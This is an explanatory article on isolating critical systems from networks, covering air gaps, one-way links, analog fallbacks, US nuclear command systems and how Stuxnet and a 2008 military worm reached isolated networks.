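# Disconnecting Critical Systems and AI Models from Digital Networks as a Safety Measure

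## What it means to disconnect a system, and what it is meant to prevent

Disconnecting a system as a safety measure means deliberately removing links between it and digital networks. Some operators of weapons, power grids, voting systems and hospitals do this to keep intruders away from machines whose failure they could not tolerate. Developers of AI models use versions of it during training and testing, partly for the same reason and partly to keep the models from acting on anything outside. An operator may just unplug a cable, or may replace the computer with a person, paper or a mechanical part, which is called de-digitization.

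Engineers distinguish between information technology (IT), which handles office work such as email, billing and personnel files, and operational technology (OT), which controls physical processes such as switches, pumps and turbines. A break-in on the IT side leads to lost data or money, while one on the OT side can break machinery. Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research center, showed this in 2007 by wrecking a diesel generator using only software commands. *The Limits to Digitalization* (2022), a slide deck by Philipp Reisinger of the Austrian security research center SBA Research, describes that test and a 2021 attack on the office network of Colonial Pipeline, a US fuel carrier. The attackers never touched the OT network, yet the fuel stopped flowing, supposedly because the company could not run the pipeline without a billing system on the IT side. Disconnecting the two networks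 from each other would have protected the pumps, but customers would still have been left without fuel.

### Air gaps, one-way links and software walls

The strictest way to isolate a network is an air gap. The Committee on National Security Systems (2015), which sets terms for US agencies that handle classified information, defines it as an "interface between two systems" that "are not connected physically" and between which "any logical connection is not automated", meaning that data crosses "only manually, under human control". This wording comes from an internet engineering glossary. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) repeats it in its own *Glossary*, but warns readers not to treat the entries there as official or preferred definitions.

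By this definition, data can still cross an air gap, but a person has to carry it. Some transfers are usually necessary because software patches, configuration files and files from contractors all need a way in, as the ISA Global Cybersecurity Alliance, an industry group for industrial control security, points out. The definition also leaves out wireless connections. *Definition of "Air Gapped"* (Josefowitz, 2022) quotes a message in which Ben Wilson proposed adding the words "or wirelessly" during a 2022 mailing-list discussion among the people who write rules for website certificates. NIST also uses the term more loosely in its *logical perimeter* entry, which applies "air gap" to the point where a responsible person reviews what leaves a system, even if the system is not physically disconnected. An organization that calls a system air-gapped could therefore be using either meaning.

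A data diode partly disconnects a system by letting data "travel only in one direction", as NIST's *Data Diode* entry describes it. A common design puts a light source at one end of an optical fiber and only a light sensor at the other, so no signal can come back whatever the software on either side does. Most network software fails if it receives no replies. A unidirectional gateway solves this problem. NIST's *unidirectional gateway* entry describes it as one-way hardware plus software that copies databases and imitates the servers on the far side, but the *Data Diode* entry gives the two terms as synonyms, so usage is not settled. A diode pointing outward lets engineers watch a plant's safety system without being able to alter it, which is the use that MITRE's *Directional Network Link* entry recommends. A diode pointing inward stops secrets from leaving, but admits malicious files as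 readily as useful ones.

Many networks that their owners describe as separate share equipment and rely on settings to keep their traffic apart. The usual method is a virtual local area network (VLAN), in which one physical switch divides traffic into isolated groups. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber intelligence agency, rates such controls "minimally effective" in a guide written with international partners, and accepts them only as a stopgap, because anyone who gains control of the settings can remove the separation. In the guide, physical separation means that the critical network shares no switch, router, repeater or computer with any other, and that nobody can control its backup power from outside. Even then, hidden dependencies may remain. A control network that takes its clock signal, staff logins or backups from the office network will falter when someone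 cuts the link, and operators often discover this only by trying it.

Operators spread over a wide area cannot always own all the lines that connect their sites. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends that these operators use strong encryption over the telephone company's lines and treat those lines as hostile. Encryption stops outsiders from reading or altering the traffic, but it does not keep an operator connected when the telephone company's network goes down.

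### Four measures under one name

"Taking it offline" can refer to at least four different decisions, and they protect against different things.

An operator can keep software out of a function altogether, or remove it later. Austria's paper elections are an example in Reisinger's slides, and cash is another. A remote attacker can't alter a banknote, but a banknote also can't be sent electronically, so paying someone at a distance takes longer. Both the protection and the loss of speed last as long as the function stays off the computer.

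An analog fallback keeps the computer in normal use and a non-digital method ready for emergencies. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching cadets to navigate by the stars once satellite navigation arrived in the late 1990s, then brought the course back because of worries about cybersecurity. A contributor to the law and policy site Just Security described such choices as "strategic retreats from digital dependence". A sextant can't prevent the jamming of a satellite signal, but it shortens the time a ship is lost if someone aboard has practiced using it.

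Permanent isolation keeps the computers but removes their network links. The software still has all its flaws, but an attacker on the internet can't reach them directly.

Isolation on demand also keeps the links, but cuts them when danger threatens. The Australian Signals Directorate reserves the word "isolation" for this ability to disconnect and keep operating alone, and treats physical separation as the groundwork that makes it possible. The operator keeps the benefits of a connection for most of the year, but may disconnect too late. The directorate's guide warns that state-sponsored intruders enter infrastructure networks in advance, to be in position for a crisis. Cutting the link afterward leaves an intruder's software inside with the equipment, although it does stop the intruder from controlling that software.

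Sometimes a system is disconnected by lucky accident. When the NotPetya malware spread through the shipping company Maersk in 2017, it destroyed the servers that record who may log in, and the company had no offline backup of them. One copy survived in Ghana because a local power failure had knocked that server off the network, and Maersk rebuilt from it. Reisinger lists the episode under missing fallbacks, which seems right, since the company should have had a policy of keeping an offline copy.

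### The argument for giving something up

*Surviving on a Diet of Poisoned Fruit* (Danzig, 2014) argues that digital systems are insecure because of the same properties that make them useful. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, wrote the report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Its executive summary, reprinted in Just Security's *New Cybersecurity Primer by the Center for a New American Security*, describes these properties. Communication gives intruders a way in. Storing data in one place makes work efficient but multiplies what a single theft can take. Machines that carry out any instruction will also carry out bad ones, and a small change to one part can subvert the whole system. Systems that let one person do what once needed several signatures lose the check those signatures provided.

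The argument depends most on the complexity of software. Windows 10 contains about fifty million lines of code, according to Marx in *Is Digital Always Better?*, and Danzig (2015), in *Surviving on a Diet of Poisoned Fruit*, a slide deck that shares the report's title, credits one large investment house with a trillion. Testers can find flaws in programs of that size but cannot show that none remain, because the parts can interact in far more ways than anyone can try. In a 2015 hacking contest described in Danzig's slides, one man working alone broke three leading web browsers, all made by companies with large security staffs. Programmers can prove a small program correct against a written specification, and such proofs may yet reach much larger programs, but a proof covers only what the specification mentions. The claim that complex software cannot be shown to be free of flaws is therefore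 a strong claim about what can be done in practice.

Attackers can exploit a flaw only if they can reach it. Marx argues that connection removes the barrier of distance. An attacker had to go to an analog system in person, and that requirement alone kept most attackers away. Marx also describes a danger that needs no attacker. Drawing on the sociologist Charles Perrow's work on accidents, Marx observes that digital devices in a plant may be cut off from the outside world but still networked to each other, so an error in one can bring down others in ways that nobody could list beforehand. An air gap around the whole plant does not reduce this danger.

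Danzig proposes deliberately giving up some digital benefits. Operators would reduce what systems can do so that they have fewer flaws, reintroduce people and non-digital parts, and design for partial failure. He limits this proposal to systems whose weakness could leave the United States unwilling to make a decision fundamental to its security or unable to act on it. He advises against regulating the rest.

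The overspeed governor, an old device, is a simple example of what a non-digital part adds. A weight on a spring sits inside a rotating machine. As the machine speeds up, the weight moves outward against the spring, and at a speed the builder chose, it trips a valve that vents the steam. No message from any network can change the stiffness of the spring. However, the governor protects only against overspeed. It does not keep information confidential, and a person with a wrench can disable it.

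Andy Bochman, a grid strategist at Idaho National Laboratory, built a method around limits of this kind. His starting point, in CyberWire's *A new approach to mission critical systems* (2018), is blunt: "if you're targeted, you will be compromised", however good the ordinary defenses. He wants companies to keep up those defenses everywhere. For the few functions whose loss would finish the company, the laboratory's method has four steps, which Buntz (2018), in *Giving Low-Tech, Industrial-Grade Cyber Defense Its Due*, sets out:

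1. The company identifies the functions that must not fail.
2. It maps all the hardware, software, people and outside firms that touch them.
3. People with experience of attacking systems look for the easiest routes to the worst outcome.
4. Engineers block those routes, where they can, with something that software cannot override.

Bochman's standard example is a hardwired vibration sensor that shuts down a machine that starts to shake itself apart. He agreed with Buntz that such sensors might have partly thwarted Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian centrifuges on a closed network. Another example is a trusted employee in the loop, although Bochman admits that people can be tricked. His evidence was one finished pilot at a large utility and a second in progress at the Defense Department, which is little to go on. Still, the US Congress found the general idea promising enough to order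 its own two-year pilot in 2019.

In his 2018 essay *A Rubicon*, the security analyst Dan Geer extends the argument from single machines to whole societies. He starts from the premise that risk comes from dependence. The usual remedy for unreliable equipment is a spare, which works against wear because two pumps rarely fail on the same day. It doesn't work against an intelligent attacker, because a spare of the same design has the same flaw and falls to the same attack. A backup that does the same job through a different mechanism is more useful. Geer argues that software methods mostly share a common way of failing, while manual methods mostly do not. He therefore calls for a "continuously exercised analog option". It has to be exercised because skills fade without use, and he cites airline pilots, whose ability to fly by hand decays as the autopilot takes over. He made the same point about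 dependence to The Cipher Brief after a faulty 2024 update from the security company CrowdStrike caused a failure that involved no attacker.

Geer calls the inefficiency of manual methods a "cheap price", and notes that society has already paid for those that still exist, whereas rebuilding them after they have decayed would cost more than anyone could raise. The claim about rebuilding is plausible, but he offers no figures to show that the inefficiency is cheap, and that surely depends on the function. Signing a paper takes a minute, while staffing every remote substation for manual operation may be impossible.

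### What the cut takes away

Bochman himself raises one of the better objections to disconnection. Remote access lets a company repair a serious flaw on thousands of machines from one desk, but he calls it "a blessing and a curse" because an intruder with stolen passwords can use the same channel. Removing the channel eliminates that risk but also prevents remote repairs. The Australian Signals Directorate, which urges operators to prepare for isolation, acknowledges that isolated systems fall behind on patches, that outside defenders see less of what happens in them, and that infected portable drives become a bigger danger. The machines that check those drives may also miss updates.

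AI strengthens the case for disconnecting systems, but also the case for keeping them connected. Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, wrote in 2026 that AI systems had become dramatically better within a few months at finding and exploiting flaws automatically, and that they were also getting better at patching. Flaws that attackers can reach over a network are therefore more dangerous, which favors disconnection. But connection also becomes more valuable as patching improves, because a machine that somebody visits only twice a year gets little benefit from daily fixes.

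Eric Byres, a specialist in control-system security, rejected the idea of isolation in a 2013 article, Communications of the ACM's *The Air Gap*, calling it "unrealistic in an increasingly connected world". His best evidence comes from Sean McGurk, who had directed the US government's cybersecurity coordination center. In hundreds of assessments at private companies, McGurk's teams never found the operations network separate from the business network. They counted eleven direct connections on average and as many as 250. Part of the explanation is that people work around strict rules. According to ISA Global Cybersecurity Alliance's *The Air Gap Myth and Reality*, when a company denies engineers remote access, some of them set up a mobile hotspot to get their work done, while the company still believes its network is isolated.

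These numbers are old, and they come from systems that were believed to be air-gapped but were not, so they don't measure how well a real air gap works. Byres himself allows that nuclear reactor controls may have real ones. But a manager who wrongly believes a system is air-gapped has probably also skipped the monitoring that would have exposed the connection, and is then worse off than one who knows the system is online and monitors it.

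Fallbacks are also difficult to maintain. Reisinger lists too few staff to do the work by hand, skills that fade without drills, and suppliers who no longer sell the analog parts or spares for them. A company that can run on paper may also depend on suppliers that cannot.

### Sorting attackers by what they need

Whether a particular disconnection is worthwhile depends on which attackers the operator expects. It helps to sort them by the access they need rather than by their skill.

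Most outside attackers need remote access because they work from another city or country, often against many targets at once. Cutting the network link removes their direct route. An air gap does little against insiders, who already have authorized access and may do harm on purpose or by mistake, and it can concentrate power in the few people who carry data across. A supply-chain attacker gets in through equipment, software or services that the operator chose to install. An air gap doesn't stop a compromised product from arriving this way, although it may stop the product from sending data out or receiving new commands. Danzig's slides list insiders and the hardware supply chain as dangers separate from software complexity, which suits his purposes because simpler software would not remove either.

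The last class needs physical presence, which can mean only being within radio range. In July 2025 the House Homeland Security Committee (2025) received testimony about a flaw in the radio link that controls train brakes in the United States. The system has no internet connection to cut, so an attacker has to be within radio range of a train, but needs no ticket, badge or key. Smith, the researcher who reported the flaw, described that range as "a very long distance" and spoke of derailments and a national shutdown. The railroads' association had resisted a fix for years and does not expect to replace the system before 2027.

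Each case of disconnection raises four questions. Did the operator disconnect a cable, change a setting or remove the software itself? Which routes did that close, and to which of these attackers? Which routes stayed open, whether through staff, suppliers, portable drives, radio or a forgotten link? And what were the drawbacks for the operator, in expense, delay, missed repairs and less ability to monitor its own machines?

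## Nuclear command: old computers, private lines and their replacement

Nobody can simply disconnect a nuclear command system, because it has to carry a president's order to crews in bombers, submarines and missile bunkers, even after an attack has destroyed part of it. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) quotes the Defense Department's official requirement that the system ensure "authorized employment" of the weapons and guard against "accidental, inadvertent, or unauthorized access". The usual shorthand for this is "always/never", meaning that an authorized order must always get through and an unauthorized one must never do so.

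Disconnection mostly helps with "never", because each link removed is one less place to insert a false order, but it hurts "always", because it also leaves one less way for a real order to arrive. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each channel fails one time in ten and lets a forged order through one time in a thousand. With a single channel, a real order gets lost 10 percent of the time. With three independent channels, that falls to 0.1 percent (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1), while the chance of a forgery getting through rises from 0.1 percent to about 0.3 percent. The extra channels reduce lost orders by much more than they increase forgeries, but a forged nuclear order could be far worse than a lost one, and the gain in reliability disappears if all three channels depend on the same faulty part.

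The United States uses many channels of different kinds, with, by some estimates, about 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. For warning of an attack, it checks two sources that work on different physical principles, such as radar and infrared satellites, a practice the military calls dual phenomenology. Geer recommends the same for backups. The system also keeps people at the points where an order is carried out. In a 2024 defense law, Congress stated that artificial intelligence should not compromise "the principle requiring positive human actions in execution" of a president's decision. A person in the chain works partly like an air gap, because nothing crosses automatically, but that person still acts on information from sensors and messages.

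### The system with the floppy disks

One of the channels is the Strategic Automated Command and Control System (SACCS), which sends and receives the emergency messages that could carry a launch order. In May 2016 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, listed it among the government's oldest computer systems. GAO's *Information Technology* testimony described the equipment that made SACCS famous, an IBM Series/1 computer from the 1970s that used 8-inch floppy disks. GAO gave the system's age as 53 years, but IBM introduced the Series/1 only in 1976, according to NPR's *U.S. Nuclear System Relies On Outdated Technology Such As Floppy Disks*, so that figure presumably includes an earlier version.

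GAO complained that replacement parts for the system had become obsolete and hard to find. A Pentagon spokeswoman told NPR that the system remained in use because "it still works", and that newer storage would replace the disks by the end of 2017. The Hill's *US nuclear emergency messaging system still uses floppy disks* adds that the department had begun replacing the full system that March and meant to finish by 2020.

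Officials also defended the old equipment as a security measure. The Air Force did so in 2014, when *60 Minutes* showed the disks to the public. FedTech (2016) reported the Defense Department's argument that the technology isolated the system. The Washington Times (2019) quoted Lieutenant Colonel Jason Rossi, whose squadron ran SACCS, as saying, "You can't hack something that doesn't have an IP address."

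The squadron had already replaced the disks in June 2019, about a year and a half late, with what Rossi called a "highly secure solid state digital storage solution", according to Insinna in *The US nuclear forces' Dr. Strangelove-era messaging system*. IFLScience attributes the change to maintenance problems; security was not the reason. *Air Force finally retires 8-inch floppies from missile launch control system* (2019) reports that the IBM computers stayed, in part because they were reliable and secure. By then the central computer had run without interruption in the same place for more than forty years, and the Air Force began building a new data center to house it, according to Oakes in *New construction begins at Offutt, SACCS to receive new home*.

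### Old, simple and isolated

Rossi went on to call the system old and very good, which mixes together several properties that need not occur together.

An IP address is the number that internet equipment uses to find a machine. An attacker on the internet cannot send anything to a computer without one, so the computer has real network isolation. That isolation comes from the private lines, not from the age of the machines. A new computer on the same lines would be just as hard to reach from the internet, and an engineer with the right adapter could put a 1976 computer online. SACCS is also itself a network, which relays messages and targeting information to forces across the Air Force. An attacker who got onto one of its lines or terminals would not need an IP address. Rossi was therefore right that remote attackers have no direct route, but his claim as worded is too strong.

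Obscurity also protects an old system. Few people can still program a Series/1, and few attackers own one to practice on. That probably stops amateurs, but a government with years to prepare could find a machine and learn it. Obscurity also makes the system harder to maintain, because its owner has to find parts and train staff for equipment that nobody makes anymore.

Danzig recommends simplicity, which means having less software. The old floppy disks held so little data that an intruder could carry little in or out on one. An ordinary flash drive holds as much as 3.2 million of them, according to a GAO comparison repeated in The Hill. The weapons themselves are a better example of simplicity. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity* (2023) reports a preliminary finding by the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency that builds and maintains US warheads, that older designs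 such as the W78 contain little information technology that is at risk. Simplicity is the only one of these protections that needs no secrecy and no guarded line, because nobody can attack software that isn't there. Engineers could also build a new weapon with equally little software.

When the Air Force replaced the disks in 2019, it kept the computers and still described the system as secure, which shows that the disks had not been isolating it. A disk could have carried malware into the isolated system, much as an infected flash drive compromised classified military networks in 2008. The Air Force has released few details of the new storage, so people outside the military do not know whether it reduces or increases this risk.

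### Fifty missiles out of contact

On October 23, 2010, launch officers at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost contact with 50 Minuteman III missiles for nearly 45 minutes. These were a third of the base's missiles and one-ninth of the country's land-based force. The Air Force looked for an attacker but found none.

Hardened cables link the missiles' separate silos to underground control centers. Each center has a crew of two officers and controls ten silos, according to GAO's *ICBM Modernization* (2025), so a squadron of 50 missiles has five centers. The centers take turns communicating with the missiles, each in its own time slot. One center transmitted out of turn, according to Lieutenant Colonel John Thomas, an Air Force spokesman quoted in Cronk's *No Significant Threat From Missile Communication Glitch, Officials Say* (2010), and the crews received information they could not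 verify. They regained contact when they isolated that center and shut it down, General Frank Klotz said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Closer to the Root Cause*.

Investigators suspected a faulty circuit board, and DefenceTalk's *US investigates nuclear missile incident* reported that the same type of part had failed at two other missile control centers in the late 1990s. But Thomas said in Taipei Times (2010) that the fault could lie in the part, its installation or "the way that it was queried".

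The seriousness of the failure is disputed. The Air Force said it never lost the ability to launch, because an airborne control center could have taken over. John Noonan, a former missile officer at the base, disagreed with that reassurance in *Ex-Missileer*, published by Air & Space Forces Magazine. Over 300 day-long shifts, he had seen contact with a single missile drop perhaps three or four times, and here "one little circuit board" had cut off fifty. Both accounts can be true, because the aircraft was a different kind of backup. If it was ready that morning, the "always" requirement was still met.

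Preventing unauthorized use, the "never" half of the requirement, also depends on some links, so an operator can't improve it just by cutting more of them. A commander who loses contact with a silo doesn't know whether someone is breaking into it. Arms Control Wonk's *Out of Control* (2010) quotes the journalist Marc Ambinder as explaining that the status the missiles fell into also affected built-in security features such as intrusion alarms. (The post blamed a power failure, which the Air Force denied.) Security teams had to survey all 50 sites with television cameras, and physically inspecting them took several hours.

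Keeping the network private could not have prevented this failure, because the fault began in one machine inside the network and spread to neighboring machines over a shared internal line. Marx warned of this kind of failure in closed plants.

### Twenty aircraft, by tail number

The clearest official advice to separate forces from networks comes from the Defense Science Board's *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat* (2013). Twenty-four members of the board, a committee of outside advisers to the Secretary of Defense, spent eighteen months on the study. They sorted attackers into six tiers. The bottom two use known flaws, the middle two discover new ones, and the top two can spend billions of dollars and several years creating flaws in systems that didn't have them. Only a few countries, including the United States, China and Russia, were in the top two tiers.

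The board concluded that nobody could confidently defend against attackers in the top tiers. In military exercises, even small teams simulating bottom-tier attacks with tools from the internet did so much damage that organizers typically had to restart without them.

The board mainly reported that it did not know how well the nuclear forces would withstand a top-tier cyberattack. The military regularly checked them for reliability, but it had not tested most of the systems from end to end against such an attack. A 2007 Air Force study had covered part of the problem for land-based missiles. The board wanted Strategic Command, which runs nuclear operations, to make sure the forces and their communications would work even if the attacker had help from insiders or had tampered with the supply chain.

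The board's advice to isolate was about conventional forces. It feared that after a catastrophic cyberattack, a president might find that only the nuclear weapons still worked, so it proposed setting aside a small conventional force that would survive. This could be, for example, 20 bombers from a fleet of hundreds, "designated by tail number". These aircraft would stay apart from the rest and fly no other missions. The board gave the B-52, which serves in both nuclear and conventional roles, as an example of the sharing it wanted to avoid. An aircraft that flew ordinary missions half the time would keep returning to the ordinary networks for maintenance and planning. The set-aside force would also have its own command channels and simplified operating systems held in reserve for war.

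The board acknowledged that the separated aircraft would be "slightly less" capable than the others in peacetime, because they would lose the shared networks' support, but expected them to be far more capable under cyberattack. This seems plausible, but the board had found no existing measure that could predict how secure a given system was, so the comparison rests on its members' judgment. The board chose so few aircraft because protecting every conventional force to this standard would have required far more money and staff than the department could provide.

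A later task force of the board applied some of the same thinking to nuclear weapons, advising that new nuclear systems should not be "networked by default", according to Federal News Network. The systems could still be networked, but someone would have to justify each connection first.

### Replacement by software, and its delays

The United States is now replacing most of this equipment at once. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2025 that sustaining and modernizing nuclear command would cost $154 billion from 2025 through 2034. The work includes new warning satellites, communications satellites and command aircraft. The Congressional Research Service notes that defense officials have discussed integrating nuclear and conventional command systems, and that the Defense Department has looked to commercial systems for future improvements. Either step would add links and suppliers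 to the nuclear command system.

The largest change is Sentinel, the missile that will replace Minuteman III. It has new launch systems and new command equipment, which the Air Force describes in DVIDS's *Delivering deterrence* as having "built-in adaptability for the digital era". Public documents don't specify which networks Sentinel will join. A digital system can still run on private lines, but software built to adapt will need regular updates.

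The software is also late. GAO's *Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Modernization Faces Critical Risks and Opportunities* (2026) calls Sentinel "software-intensive" and reports that the Air Force and its contractor have not finalized the software design, almost ten years after the program began. The first flight has slipped about four years, to March 2028. The Air Force estimates the cost at $141 billion or more. In January 2024 the program exceeded a legal limit on cost growth, and the Pentagon withdrew its approval for the development phase while the Air Force restructured the program. The Air Force now promises a first capability in the early 2030s. GAO's yearly review of weapons programs still found serious problems of cost, schedule and design, according to Defense Daily's *GAO* (July 2026). The same round of reviews reported a delay to the Navy's new aircraft for relaying orders to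 submarines, according to The War Zone's *Navy's New Doomsday Plane Delayed*.

As a result, Minuteman III may have to serve until 2050, 14 years longer than planned and 80 years after the Air Force first deployed it with an intended life of ten years. The older technology will stay in use because its replacement is late, not because anyone decided it was safer.

According to GAO, the Air Force has had permission since 2020 to hold fewer test flights of its aging missiles each year, to save parts for later tests. These flights show whether the missiles are still reliable and accurate, so the shortage of parts also leaves the Air Force knowing less about them. Program officials are confident that the missile can last, but they acknowledge that small electronic components on the ground, such as resistors and capacitors, could degrade to unacceptable levels. Training a missile maintainer takes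 about six years. The Air Force expects to need up to 19 percent more launch officers and 10 percent more maintainers during the changeover, because it plans to assign each of them to either the old system or the new one.

### What insiders and suppliers could still do

An old, simple machine without a network can still be compromised, as a case described by the Defense Science Board shows. Starting in the late 1970s, Soviet intelligence obtained every keystroke typed on 16 IBM electric typewriters in the US embassy in Moscow and the US mission in Leningrad. The typewriters had no software and no internet to connect to, but someone had altered them before or during their use. The United States learned of this only through a tip from an allied intelligence service. The board concluded that testing and inspection rarely catch such changes and that spies are a better source of warning.

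It also found that counterfeit parts were widespread in military systems and had come through commercial suppliers. Old and new equipment are probably exposed in different ways. Old equipment may need parts that are no longer made, and buyers may have to get them from resellers who can't say where they came from. New equipment has a known maker, but it contains far more chips and code, some of it from abroad, which gives an attacker more places to hide a change.

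Even a nuclear weapon with little software is made using machines that contain a lot of it. NNSA officials told GAO that the agency's eight sites could have hundreds of thousands of operational technology systems, from fire suppression to the printers that make polymer components. They estimated that the Kansas City plant alone had about 46,000, not counting those that run the building. There was no complete inventory, which NNSA would need to isolate them all. By May 2023 each site had identified its most critical function, using a method from Idaho National Laboratory, where Bochman developed his. Only the Nevada site had gone on to break that function down into its systems, assess the risk to each and identify remedies.

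Newer weapon designs, due to enter the stockpile after 2030, may contain more information technology than the old ones. In 2023 NNSA had no official definition of "nuclear weapons IT" and no realistic model of how an attacker would target a weapon, although it was working on both. Three years later GAO still described the work on cyber risks to weapons and manufacturing equipment as in its early stages, and said that an insider-threat program the agency had started in 2014 was not yet fully in place.

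These findings show that precautions are unfinished. They don't establish whether anyone has tampered with an American weapon or forged an order. The two-officer crew guards against a single disloyal launch officer, but it offers much less protection against a maintainer or supplier whose work the crew never sees.

Too little is public for anyone outside the government to say whether the Series/1 on its private lines is safer than the system that will replace it. The Air Force has not published how messages enter SACCS, whether any other system feeds it, or what the new storage changed. GAO's 2025 report is the public version of a classified one, and it leaves out the table of specific risks to keeping Minuteman III in service. Congress has ordered a yearly assessment of whether nuclear command can withstand a cyberattack, and a separate independent review of the risk that a cyberattack could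 lead to the unauthorized or inadvertent use of a weapon. The Congressional Research Service lists both but reports no findings.

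## Natanz and classified networks: how isolated systems were reached

Much more is public about the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, in central Iran, where attackers did get past an air gap. Thousands of centrifuges there spun uranium gas to concentrate the isotope that reactors and bombs need. The computers controlling them had no internet connection. In 2010 security researchers discovered Stuxnet, malware that changed the speed of the centrifuge motors while showing operators normal readings recorded earlier. In *The technopolitics of cybersecurity*, Aanonsen (2025) describes years of planning by American and Israeli agencies and reports that managers at Natanz blamed human error for the damage. She also warns that the record depends on "opaque and selectively available sources", and neither government has acknowledged the operation.

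Somebody apparently carried the malware into Natanz. The well-known accounts differ on who it was and whether that person knew they were carrying it, but none involves an overlooked network connection.

### Staff, contractors and a possible recruit

Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) offered an early explanation in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, written for the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group. They thought Stuxnet first infected ordinary computers in Iran, perhaps those of the plant's staff, and that an employee then unknowingly brought it to the control system on a removable drive. The head of Iran's atomic energy organization said in November 2010 that Westerners had sent a virus to the country's nuclear sites "one year and several months ago", which fits an attack that began in 2009.

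Later evidence suggested that Stuxnet reached Natanz through suppliers. Stuxnet kept a record of the computers it passed through, and in 2014 researchers used these records to trace the first infections to five Iranian companies with likely ties to the nuclear program, according to PCWorld's *First Stuxnet Victims Were Five Iranian Industrial Automation Companies*. One was Behpajooh, an automation company in Isfahan. Kaspersky, a Russian security company, found that the most widespread version of Stuxnet infected a computer there on March 23, 2010, three weeks after its makers finished it. The computer was probably a laptop that joined the company's network only occasionally. Other versions infected the company in June 2009 and May 2010, but neither spread much. According to Threatpost's *Stuxnet's First Five Victims Provided Path to Natanz*, the malware also collected information about engineering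 projects on the machines it infected. A contractor was therefore worth infecting even if none of its engineers ever went to Natanz.

*More on Stuxnet* (Schneier, 2013) quotes Ralph Langner, a German control-systems specialist, who described such contractors as "lousy at cybersecurity", however good they were at their narrow engineering tasks. Langner added that the industry had worried for years about disloyal insiders but had not considered insiders who help an attacker without knowing it. A visiting engineer with an infected laptop is both an insider and a supplier, and vetting that engineer's loyalty would not have helped.

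Another account is that a recruited agent brought Stuxnet into Natanz. In 2019 two journalists reported in Yahoo News that a mechanic working for the Dutch intelligence service AIVD, whom they believed to be Iranian, had released it there. In January 2024 the Dutch newspaper De Volkskrant instead named a Dutch engineer, Erik van Sabben, according to Iran International's *New Revelations Shed More Light On Sabotage Of Iran Nuclear Program*. One of the newspaper's sources said the malware was on a water pump that van Sabben installed. Langner replied that "a water pump cannot carry a copy of Stuxnet", according to SecurityWeek's *Dutch Engineer Used Water Pump...* (2024), and Michael Hayden, who ran the CIA at the time of the attack, would not confirm the route because it was still classified. Van Sabben, who died soon after the attack, may not have known what he was carrying. Wouter Scherpenisse,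 a researcher at Erasmus University Rotterdam, calls the Dutch service's active role an assumption in Erasmus School of Law's *The Stuxnet Operation*.

The contractor and agent accounts could both be right, because Stuxnet had several versions. An early version, which closed valves on the centrifuges, was apparently active by late 2007, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013). Scherpenisse said in IO+'s *Operation Stuxnet* that the first version needed someone with physical access to the complex. The attackers may have used an agent for that version and contractors for the 2009 and 2010 versions. This would explain most of the evidence, but no public document confirms it.

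Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, suggested another route when he told reporters that the attackers had installed software "in electronic parts", which would be a supply-chain attack. He may have been loosely describing Stuxnet, but Albright and colleagues also mention reports that a foreign intelligence service had sabotaged Turkish-made motor controllers at a smaller pilot plant at Natanz.

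### About a thousand centrifuges

The best evidence of damage comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors counted the centrifuges every few months. The number installed peaked at 8,692 in November 2009. By the agency's next report, in February 2010, Iran had disconnected 1,804 machines, which made up 11 of the 18 groups in one part of the plant. Albright and colleagues estimated that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges around that time, presumably because they had broken. Officials close to the agency put the normal breakage rate at up to 10 percent a year, or about 870 machines at the plant's peak size. The plant therefore seems to have lost more centrifuges in a few months than would normally break in a year.

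Stuxnet may not have broken all the centrifuges that failed. One speed setting in its code, 1,064 hertz, matches the normal speed that a government official had given for Iran's centrifuges two years earlier, so its makers very probably designed it for those machines. But Albright and colleagues could not confirm that the plant used the type of motor controller that Stuxnet attacked, because even the IAEA did not know which type Iran had installed. The centrifuges in that part of the plant may also have been badly made, although this would not explain why they took so long to fail. *Iran's Nuclear Setbacks*, published by the United States Institute of Peace, adds a shortage of good parts as a possible cause. In *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, Barzashka (2013) calls the evidence of Stuxnet's impact "circumstantial and inconclusive" and argues that the attack may even have benefited Iran on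 balance.

Estimates of the delay to Iran's program differ even more. The Erasmus article puts the delay at several years. Rebecca Slayton, a Cornell University researcher, puts it at less than three months in the Belfer Center's *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (2017). By February 2011 Albright's institute had concluded that Stuxnet slowed the plant's expansion but did not delay the build-up of enriched uranium, according to the Iran Times. The institute also said the loss of centrifuges could have hurt more than its size suggests, since Iran may have had materials for only 12,000 to 15,000 in total. Iran's stockpile of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 kilograms in 2013, according to the Cato Institute's *Cyberwar Iran Won't Work. Here's Why*. It might have grown faster without Stuxnet, but a delay of several years is hard to reconcile with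 these numbers.

Natanz also offers a partial test of the hardwired vibration sensor that Bochman recommends. According to Albright and colleagues, each centrifuge had a vibration sensor that could prompt the control system to isolate a shaking machine and empty the gas from its group. Researchers found nothing in Stuxnet that would have blocked the emptying. But the sensors acted through a computer, and nobody outside Iran knows whether it was separate from the ones Stuxnet had taken over. The sensors may have saved many of the centrifuges if it was separate, but the attackers could perhaps have overridden them if it was not.

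### A flash drive at a Middle East base

In the fall of 2008 a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next, spread through both classified and unclassified US military networks on flash drives and other portable media. William Lynn, the deputy secretary of defense, disclosed this in 2010 and called it the most significant breach of US military computers ever, according to *Lynn Outlines Cyber Threats, Defensive Measures* (Daniel, 2010). CHDS's *2008 Cyberattack United States DoD* quotes a speech in which he said that until then the Pentagon had not believed anyone could get into its classified networks.

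Lynn gave two descriptions of how the worm reached the classified network. In a magazine article, he wrote that a foreign intelligence agency had put the code on a flash drive, which someone inserted into a military laptop at a base in the Middle East. In the speech, he said that someone had used a drive to move data from the unclassified network to the classified one. Both could describe parts of the same incident. The second describes an ordinary task, since staff who work on two separate networks often need a file from one on the other.

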